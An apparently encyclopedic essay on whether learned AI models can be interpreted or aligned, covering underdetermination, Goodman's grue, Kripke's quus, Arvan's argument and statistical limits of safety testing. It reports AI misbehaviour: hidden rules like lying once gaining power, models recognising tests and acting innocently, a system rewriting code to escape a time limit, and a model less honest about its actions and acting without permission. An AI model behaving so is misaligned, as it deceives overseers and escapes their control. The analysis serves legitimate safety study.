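# Theoretical limits on interpreting and aligning learned AI models

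## What does it mean to know what a model has learned?

Developers of a modern AI system design a training process instead of writing the rules by which the system answers. This process sets the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the finished model does. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model has learned by studying its numbers and outputs. Alignment researchers try to make the model act as its designers or users intend. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that one or both of these aims are impossible in principle. Others reply that these arguments rely on a standard of certainty when good evidence would be enough, or that they apply only to worst cases. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by "knowing what a model has learned" and by "impossible".

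### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as text, into an output through layers of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times with more examples. For a language model, the desired output is at first the next word or word fragment of a text. To turn the model into an assistant, developers then train it on answers that people or other models have written or rated.

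The loss depends only on the examples, so many different functions can fit them equally well. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions from inputs to outputs, and the network can express almost all of them. If training fixes the output on half of the inputs, the other 64 outputs stay free, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 billion billion, agree with every example.

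This point also has experimental support. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and others gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard image collection. Networks took not much longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the true ones. Memorising random labels didn't help them classify new photographs, whereas networks trained on the true labels do this well. So something besides fit to the training examples must determine which of the functions that fit them a network learns.

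Suppose developers train an assistant to answer questions truthfully. People mark its answers right or wrong, and training favours the answers marked right. At least two rules fit this training: "give the true answer" and "give the answer that the markers would believe". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described a problem of this kind in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls two rules much like these "direct translation" and "human simulator". *ELK Proposal*, a response to ARC's problem, points out that the human simulator gives the answer marked right on every training question, because it reproduces the process that produced the labels. If the markers sometimes err, the human simulator fits the labels better than true answers do.

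### Four objects of knowledge

A person who asks what this assistant has learned may mean its function, the mapping from every possible input to the model's output or to its probabilities over outputs. Someone who knew the function would know how the assistant answers any question, including ones nobody has asked yet.

The question may instead concern the algorithm, the procedure by which the network gets from input to output. Two assistants could agree on every sum even if one carries digits and the other uses a different method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

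Somebody may also make sense of the assistant's answers as a whole by ascribing a goal to it, such as telling the truth, pleasing the markers, or getting through training unaltered to pursue something else later. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such talk. *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics of work on AI risk, has at least one author who takes it quite literally. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is more guarded, and calls the methods that map a network's internals onto everyday psychological categories too fragile to give researchers the results they need.

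Finally, a user or regulator may care about only one property, for example that the assistant never states a false dose for a medicine. Such a property has the form "for every input x, the output f(x) meets condition C".

The algorithm determines the function, and the function determines every property of this form. The reverse does not hold in either case, so a property can be provable even when the function cannot be known. For example, if the software around the assistant deletes every digit and number word from its answers, the assistant as a whole never states a dose, whatever its network computes. A proof that nobody can know the network's function would not affect that guarantee. The deletions would also make the assistant less useful, as is usual with guarantees this easy to obtain. It is harder to say whether the function also determines the goal, since two observers could agree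 on every output and still disagree about what the outputs are for.

### A complete description that is hard to use

In one sense the developer already knows everything, because she has the weights and the weights determine the function. Anyone with the weights can run the model on any input they can write down, and the same weights and input give the same output probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that takes weights to functions the parameter-function map. They write it M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ, where Θ is the set of possible weight settings, F is the set of functions the network can express, and f_θ is the function that setting θ produces. Many settings produce the same function. In the seven-input network, reordering the neurons within each hidden layer, along with their connections, changes no output, and this alone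 gives a typical setting about 7 × 10⁹⁵ equivalents.

A researcher cannot write down every input and output of the function a language model computes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments accepts about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 fragments each. She lacks a description of the function that is short enough to read in full and tells her something about inputs she has not run.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe the difficulty of understanding a network as a problem of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, and the networks that play it well reflect the game's complexity. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a broadly capable system should be even harder to compress, because most of what it must store is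 particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them, and neither fact can be derived from anything shorter. They suggest that understanding may be impossible, and that researchers might look for ways to prove that it is.

Description length makes "short" precise. It is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a given language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts:

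K(x) = min { length of p : p outputs x and halts }.

For a function, the program must return the right output for each input. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) fixes one universal programming language for the definition and notes that the choice hardly matters. This is because, by the invariance theorem, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* cautions that no computer program can find the shortest program for every set of data, and that for small data sets the constant may outweigh everything else.

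Under this definition, the complexity of the function a model computes is at most the combined length of its weights and the code that runs them, because together they are a program for that function. This bound can be very loose. The 2,000 weights of the seven-input network take up about 64,000 bits at ordinary precision, while a table of its outputs takes 128. For a language model, the weights are far shorter than the table. A trillion weights come to roughly 10¹³ bits, while the table would need 10⁴⁷⁰ rows for the 100-fragment prompts alone.

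A short description of a network may still be unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks for ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people cannot make sense of the compressed versions. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) accordingly counts a description as an algorithm only if it is both succinct and intelligible, which rules out the full list of a network's matrices. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but considers it reasonable to expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. This modest expectation seems right. The balloon argument applies to a description of everything a model has stored, and is much weaker against a short account of one part,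 such as how the assistant adds.

Partial accounts are also enough for the working definition that Sharkey and colleagues adopt, because understanding in their sense comes in degrees. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely.

### Two kinds of evidence

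Researchers who want such an account mainly have two kinds of evidence about the finished model, its behaviour and its internals. Its behaviour is the outputs they have observed on the inputs they have tried. Its internals are its weights and the intermediate values it computes between input and output. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) also lists a third source, the factors that went into training, such as its settings. Behaviour is easy to read but covers only the inputs somebody has tried. Because the same weights operate on every input, a discovery about them can also apply to untried inputs, but researchers must first interpret the weights.

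Either kind of evidence may fit several incompatible hypotheses, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She can't have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry distinguishes transient underdetermination, which further evidence could resolve, from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence could resolve. For the truthful assistant, the first step towards resolving it is to ask a question that the markers would get wrong, but this works only if the tester knows the right answer. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two possible worlds in which a camera shows a diamond safely in its place. In one the diamond is there, and in the other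 a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The pictures are identical, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, and a tester who sees only the pictures cannot tell when that answer is wrong.

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria leave only one admissible answer. The term comes from statistics. If y = (a + b)x, data on x and y can determine the sum a + b, but no amount of data can determine a or b separately. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to explanations of networks. They trained a tiny network on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two different candidate algorithms matched the network's internals perfectly by the field's own criteria, so the algorithm was not identifiable even though the function was completely known.

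### What "impossible" can mean

Alignment, like knowledge, needs an object, something for the model to be aligned with. In general, an aligned model acts, and is disposed to act, as its designers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily differ. For example, a patient may instruct the assistant to confirm a diagnosis, intend to find out whether it is correct, and have an interest in seeing a doctor. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad results, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

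With a target fixed, "impossible in principle" can still stand for any of the following claims.

| Claim | For the truthful assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No certainty | No evidence proves that it will be truthful everywhere | Evidence may make this very probable |
| No high confidence | No evidence makes this even probable | It may be truthful without anyone's having good reason to think so |
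| No general method | No single procedure judges every possible assistant correctly | A procedure may work for this one, or for a restricted design |
| No feasible method | A correct procedure exists but can take more computation than anyone has | Easy cases, small models and approximate answers |
| No aligned model | No assistant could meet the target | A different or looser target |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Running the seven-input network on all 128 possible inputs is enough to establish with certainty which function it computes. The same exhaustive check is possible in principle for the language model, at least for prompts of limited length, but it would take too much computation. Similarly, an argument that nobody can verify that a model is aligned does not show that nobody can build an aligned model. A developer might build one by a good method, or by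 luck, and never be able to prove that it is aligned.

The most common mistake is to conclude that we can't be highly confident because we can't be certain. *Demystifying Underdetermination* (Laudan, 1990) finds this mistake throughout the philosophy of science. It is easy to prove that indefinitely many mutually contrary theories entail any finite body of evidence. Laudan accepts the proof but calls its result extraordinarily weak, because it concerns only what deductive logic can exclude. Writers who make the mistake draw conclusions that need a much stronger premise, such as that the evidence supports all rival theories equally well. When challenged, they defend only the weak result, which nobody denies.

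The truthful assistant shows how the slip happens. Let rule A be "tell humans the truth", and let rule B be "tell humans the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie", a pair that the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses, with slightly different wording, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. Every truthful answer before that midnight fits both rules, so the answers did not prove A. Could anyone have been confident of A the day before? Bayes' rule relates the odds after some evidence E to the odds before it:

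P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The evidence is certain under both rules, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If there was good reason to start out thinking A a thousand times likelier than B, for example because of how training works, A is still a thousand times likelier. The proof that rivals exist is therefore not enough to get from "no certainty" to "no high confidence". That step also needs a premise about the starting odds or about the combined probability of all the rivals like B.

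Laudan's own answer to the strong thesis relies on principles of good reasoning that go beyond deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that for W. V. O. Quine, Laudan's main target, those principles are themselves beliefs open to revision. This leaves the strong thesis defensible as a position in the theory of knowledge but does not prove it, and the objection would apply to bridges and medicines as much as to language models.

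Arvan defends a "no high confidence" claim, that no safety test or study of a model's internals can reliably show that the model is aligned. Computer scientists have mostly argued against a general or a feasible method. Großmann cites a proof by Alfonseca and others that, for sufficiently expressive systems, whether an action will cause harm is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Großmann denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, but grants that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. He also cites Peter Eckersley's argument that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand on it, which is the closest of these results to "no aligned model".

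Other sceptics criticise interpretability research without claiming that its goals are impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the attempt to explain networks by their inner mechanisms rests on a flawed assumption and has yielded little. They are responding to optimists such as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2025 hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held that such research was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but he gave up that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He doubts that interpretability can be highly reliable, though a method that falls well short of that can still catch some deceptive models.

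## If endless functions fit the same evidence, can a model's function ever be known?

Arvan draws on two puzzles from twentieth-century philosophy to argue that no safety test or study of a model's internals can reliably show that the model is aligned. Nelson Goodman asked why some patterns in past observations justify predictions and others do not. Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person has been following one rule, when endless other rules would have given the same answers so far.

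### Green and grue

Goodman started from David Hume's older argument that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. He thought Hume had not explained which regularities people actually rely on. As an example, Goodman told a lecture audience that every word he had spoken so far had come before the lecture's final sentence, and that he hoped this had not led them to expect the same of every word he would speak.

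His best-known example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose t is still in the future and every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one of those emeralds has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after t. Goodman later had to point out that this doesn't require any emerald to change colour. Many retellings define grue things as green before t and blue after it, and he thought basically the same riddle arises there.

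Whether a word looks contrived depends on the language you start with. "Grue" looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so our word would look contrived to her. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point about simplicity. In English, "all emeralds are green before January 1, 2030, and then blue afterwards" is more complicated than "all emeralds are green". In the other language, the first hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the second has to mention a date.

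The same work says that the theory of computation does not solve the riddle, but suggests comparing how many bits each language needs to specify an arbitrary hypothesis from a class, and how fast that number grows as the class gets larger. As with any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, here about the length of one short definition, so swapping these words can't make a hugely complicated theory simple. This doesn't help with the emeralds, because the green and grue hypotheses differ in length by only about one definition.

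Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and to justify predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes this answer as rather pessimistic, because the habit may be a historical accident. People notice what green things have in common because noticing it was useful to their ancestors. The same paper says that machine-learning researchers now face similar questions. A neural network does not share this history, so it may extend different patterns to new cases than a person would.

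Goodman accepted that green emeralds confirm that emeralds are green. He wanted to know why they do, and why they don't confirm that emeralds are grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that the riddle is about which statements are "projectible", meaning that people can legitimately extend them to new cases, and not about an inability to form justified expectations. Using grue to argue that predictions about language models are never justified therefore goes well beyond Goodman.

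### Plus and quus

Kripke presented his puzzle in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many philosophers credit it to a hybrid figure they call Kripkenstein. It concerns a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

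Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* describes the "bizarre" sceptic who asks how she knows that by "+" she used to mean plus and not quus, a function that matches plus on every sum she has done but gives 5 for 68 + 57. She never told herself that 68 + 57 was 125. She wants to say that she is applying the same function as before, but Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's point that she gave herself "only a finite number of examples" of that function, and quus fits them all.

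Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a person makes her word "plus" stand for addition. He doesn't dispute arithmetic itself, but he claims that there is no such fact. According to him, neither her past answers nor anything in her mind supplies one, and even God would not find it by looking into her mind.

Two recent papers apply the example to neural networks. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) interprets Kripke as concluding that any function that fits the observed examples is a valid way of extending them. It notes that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items may well fail on lists of 20,000, or on much shorter ones, so a network can follow the intended rule on small cases and depart from it on large ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) argues that learning from past uses of an expression can explain correct behaviour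 near the training data, but does not by itself justify expecting the expression to keep its meaning arbitrarily far from that data.

Unlike a person, a network has weights that determine what it outputs for 68 + 57, and anyone can run it to find out. Kripke's question comes up only if someone asks whether a network that outputs 5 is adding incorrectly or computing quus correctly. If no fact settles that for people or machines, then no fact makes it true that a model has learned a misaligned rule instead of an aligned one. Arvan thinks misaligned models are a real danger, so he can't fully accept the conclusion of Kripke's sceptic. Goodman's riddle suits his purpose better because it concerns only what the evidence about emeralds supports, without denying that there are facts about their colour.

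### Arvan's argument

Arvan published his argument in the journal *AI & Society*, in a paper whose title calls interpretability and alignment "fool's errands", and retold it for general readers in Scientific American in January 2025. Besides the two puzzles, the paper uses underdetermination and the idea that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what observers take themselves to see depends partly on what they already believe. Its reasoning comes to roughly this:

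1. Large language models are too complex for anyone to read their functions off their weights. Researchers have to infer those functions largely from observation, both of outputs and of activity inside the network.
2. At any time, these observations cover only a tiny part of the conditions that a model could meet.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well and depart from it only under some condition that has not yet come about.
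4. Evidence that fits several functions equally well gives no reliable reason to infer one of them.
5. So nobody can reliably infer which function a model has learned, and waiting does not help, because the same holds at every later time.
6. Reliable alignment requires this knowledge, so reliable alignment is impossible.

The paper also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, but this requires further premises about how to count functions. Step 6 has a separate gap, since a developer could build an aligned model without being able to verify that it is aligned.

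Arvan supports the first two premises mainly by appeal to scale. In his Scientific American article, he writes that ChatGPT has around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, and compares this with chess, where 64 squares already allow more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe. He calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". Strictly speaking, the prompts are countable, since all finite texts can be listed one after another, but there are far too many to test, which is enough for the argument. His best support for premise 2 is that no language model has ever had power over humanity, for instance by controlling critical infrastructure. Testers can have a model simulate such control, but they must then hope that the result carries over to real situations.

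The article's main example is an assistant that tells the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies. The full wording adds that the lying starts when the model gains power over humanity at that midnight, and that it serves the model's own goals. The date has passed without any model gaining such power, so a model that followed this rule exactly would still tell the truth. Arvan could pick a later date, but the date and the power raise different problems. Waiting is enough to test what a model does after a certain date, but testing what it does with power over humanity would mean giving it that power, which nobody can do safely.

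### Gravity and the division circuit

Every measurement of gravity so far fits the theory that gravity always holds. The same measurements also fit the theories that it will stop in 2027, in 2028, or in any later year. If premise 4 is true, nobody has a reliable reason to expect gravity to work next year. Almost nobody would accept this, so a defender of the argument has to explain how language models differ from gravity.

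One answer is that people can safely prefer the simplest theory when they study nature, but not when they study the products of a learning algorithm, which can have complicated effects that nobody intended. Arvan's examples include Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot, which threatened to kill a philosophy professor within months of large language models reaching the public in late 2022, and a research system from Sakana AI, which rewrote its own code in 2024 to get around a time limit. These cases show that developers fail to foresee what training produces. They are weaker evidence for the kind of rival function in premise 3, because the misbehaviour did not stay hidden until a special moment.

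Processors are a better comparison than gravity because, like AI models, they are made by people and can have unintended effects. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Intel could not have ruled out such a flaw by trying every division. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so at a billion divisions a second the test would take about 10²² years. The company turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

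Ordinary long division shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Call the number to be divided N, the divisor D, the part of the quotient found so far Q, and the remainder R. At every stage,

N = Q × D + R,

and R is smaller than D times the place value of the latest digit. Suppose an engineer proves that this is true at the start and that each step of the circuit keeps it true. Then the final quotient is accurate to its last digit for every N and every D. Any finite set of test divisions fits an enormous number of faulty circuits, just as premise 3 would lead one to expect. The proof excludes them all, because it works from the design and not from a sample of outputs.

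This shows that people can know what a device will do on inputs they have not tried, even when endless rival functions fit the tests. It doesn't show that they can know this about a language model. Intel's engineers laid out their circuit so that other engineers could follow it, but nobody laid out a language model's weights that way. "Correct division" also has an exact definition, while "aligned" has no comparably precise one. Even for the division circuit, the proof assumes that transistors will go on working as they do now, so it doesn't give the certainty that a sceptic about gravity would demand.

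### What a dated rule requires

Unlike a grue emerald, a model that starts lying on a certain date must have some way to detect that date. The same weights and input give the same output probabilities, so a network with unchanged weights cannot switch from honest answers on 31 December to lies on 2 January unless something in the input differs. The date might appear in the developer's instructions before each conversation, or it might be inferred from a news story.

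The same is true of power. Arvan writes that a model can face endless situations, but a situation affects the model's output only through its input. If a tester could write the exact input a model would receive on gaining control of a power grid, the model would respond in the test just as it would in reality. In practice, testers can't do this, because the real input might include months of records and messages that don't exist yet, and a capable model might notice that the test versions were fake. Premise 2 is right about this, but the difficulty now lies in making realistic inputs, which testers can get better at.

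A dated rule also takes up room in the weights, because the network has to detect the date and then turn true answers into useful lies. A trillion weights hold roughly 10¹³ bits, which allow at most about 2 to the power of 10¹³ different functions. That number is enormous but finite, so not all of the "infinitely many" rivals in premise 3 are possible for any one network.

This also weakens the symmetry between green and grue. Goodman could treat the choice between the two languages as open, because nothing about emeralds favours either vocabulary. But a network's architecture and training method are set before anyone asks what it has learned, and how easily they produce date-switching rules is a factual question. Some methods favour simple functions. Dated rules are still possible, since developers often tell models the date, and researchers have deliberately trained models to change their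 behaviour on a cue. But taking one of these rival rules seriously now requires some reason to think that training would produce it.

### What the weights add

Suppose two functions agree on every answer a model has given so far but will disagree next year. One setting of the weights computes only one function, so at most one of the two fits evidence that includes the exact weights. Premise 3 is therefore false of the weights, although it is true of outputs and of activity recorded on the inputs researchers tried. So Arvan's argument depends on premise 1, that researchers cannot read the weights well enough to tell which of the two functions the model computes.

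Premise 1 does have support. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who criticize interpretability research without relying on grue, report Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement that it was giving such research a lower priority. Arvan dismisses Anthropic's claim to have "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts in its network. The worry behind this is serious, because Goodman's riddle applies to labels inside the network as well as to emeralds. When researchers label a pattern of activity "honesty", they have checked the label against a limited number of inputs, and the pattern might instead stand for "honesty until the model gains power".

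But besides observing a network and labeling what it does, a researcher can trace the connections into and out of a component, change the component, and see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and they require these explanations to be causal and falsifiable. If "honesty until the model gains power" is the right label, then some part of the network detects power and changes the model's behavior in response, and the researcher can look for that part. She may not find it among a trillion weights, and failing to find it may prove little, but that would be a limit of her methods, which better methods could overcome.

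Size alone does not establish premise 1 either. A network that only added could have a trillion weights and still have a short description. The premise depends on how much order there is to find. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) observes that modern models start out large and unorganised and gradually acquire structure during training, and that researchers have begun to uncover algorithms in that structure. A trained model has less order than the division circuit but more than a random list of numbers. How much of it people will eventually be able to read is an open empirical question, so the result Arvan calls a proof is only as secure as premise 1.

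### Confidence without certainty

Even if nobody ever learns to read the weights, premise 4 needs a defence. It treats evidence that fails to separate two functions as giving no reliable reason to prefer either. For the truthful assistant and a single rival with a future date, the evidence does leave the odds where they started. The calculation changes when it includes all the dated rivals together. Let A be the rule "always tell the truth", and let B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on be the rules "start lying in year 1", "start lying in year 2", "start lying in year 3". After n years of truthful answers, and supposing that the model follows one of these rules,

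P(A | n truthful years) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(Bₙ₊₁) + P(Bₙ₊₂) + …].

The starting probabilities add up to 1, so the total for the rivals not yet ruled out must shrink towards zero as n grows, even though infinitely many rivals always remain. For example, suppose A has a starting probability of 1/2 and the rivals have 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. After five truthful years, the surviving rivals' starting probabilities total 1/64, and the probability of A has risen to 32/33, or about 97 per cent. A person who spreads the rivals' probability over more distant dates will need to wait longer. She will eventually become confident in A unless she starts by giving it zero probability, and the existence of rivals is no reason to do that.

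This reasoning works only for rules that depend on dates. Let C be the rule "tell the truth until I gain power". Truthful answers from a model without power don't change the odds between A and C, however many years pass. Confidence in A must then come from the starting odds or from evidence other than good behaviour.

Arvan has an answer that does not rely on grue. Unlike gravity, a model with misaligned goals might have a reason to behave well only while it is being observed. He argues that language models learn to reason strategically, and that hiding misaligned goals is the best strategy for achieving them. This makes C something that training might produce, so its starting probability is well above that of an arbitrary gap in the laws of nature. There is some evidence for part of this argument. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute that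 studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2025 study by Schoen and others in which models recognised tests and acted innocently to pass ones they would otherwise have failed.

The finding is worrying for anyone who relies on behavioural tests. But researchers made it by studying models, even though Arvan argues that no research can ascertain whether a model will misbehave. He can reply that researchers catch only the models that hide badly. That may be so, but the dispute is then about how often training produces hidden goals and how well models conceal them. Those are questions for experiments, and counting the functions that fit the data does not answer them.

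### Policing in place of alignment

Arvan still thinks that "adequately aligned" behaviour can be achieved as it is among human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. Societies mostly function even though nobody can read a neighbour's mind or rule out that he will turn violent.

Some of these measures fit his argument well. A model without access to a power grid cannot misuse the grid, whatever the model has learned. But deterrence depends on a prediction that the model will respond to threats and rewards. The rule "respond to deterrence until I gain power" fits the same evidence as "always respond to deterrence", so by premise 4 nobody could rely on that prediction.

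The comparison with people also assumes that no offender is stronger than the police. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025) suggests that social control requires people to have roughly equal power and to respond genuinely to feedback, and cites authoritarian regimes and sociopaths as cases where it fails. Disapproval and exclusion work partly because no single human can overpower society. The model in Arvan's main example has just gained power over humanity, so policing would have to stop it earlier, while its behaviour still looked the same as an honest model's.

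## What can testing a model establish?

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of test results, but a tester often wants to know something much narrower than the whole function, such as how often the model fails. A sample of the model's answers can be good evidence of that.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs that users give it, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

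(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The same formula works at other levels of confidence. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough for 90% confidence that a software agent fails less than 5% of the time. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a tester can bound the failure rate of a trillion-weight model without knowing how it works.

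If a model passes ten thousand tests without failing, the tests bound its failure rate at 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that bound still allows up to 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

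| True failure rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If a model passes all 520 prompts, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a 0.5% failure rate against a 1% rate by about 14. It multiplies the odds of a 0.05% rate against a 0.1% rate by only 1.3. Kaur seems right to conclude that current tests are adequate for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

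Tests are more conclusive when they find failures. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission.

A developer who repairs each failure she finds needs to know the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. The classic estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If five kinds of failure each turned up once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has roughly a 0.5% chance of showing a new kind. But a developer who checks this estimate after every session and stops when it looks low may have stopped when it happened to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment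 Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid whenever she decides to stop. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than simpler ones based on Good's estimate.

### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader catches every failure, that the inputs come from the same mix as in real use, and that the model doesn't react to being in a test. Each assumption can be violated, and some violations are easier to correct for than others.

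Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. If there are m prompts per template and the correlation between their results is ρ, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand tests then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model as an example of unclear counting. The testers found harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. They had sampled five answers per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

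If a grader catches only a fraction s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it. Developers often use another language model as a cheap grader, and Li, Hays and colleagues show how to combine its verdicts with a smaller number of reliable ones without losing the guarantee. This requires a reliable grader for at least some answers. If the truthful assistant gives a false answer that every grader believes, s is zero for that kind of failure, and no number of tests will reveal it.

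The mix of inputs is harder to get right. An input that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 random tests, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. Testers can also miss large parts of ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers write, as they are meant to, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

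A tester can sometimes allow for such differences. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, so 10,000 tests without a failure bound it at 0.3%. But if she left out some kind of input altogether, no multiplier gives a bound, because the model could fail on every input of that kind, and that kind could make up most of its real use.

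Testers can search for rare inputs that make a model fail, which is called red-teaming. This can be far more efficient than random sampling. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. The 90% is only illustrative. To measure the real figure, testers have to run the campaign against models they know to be unsafe. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

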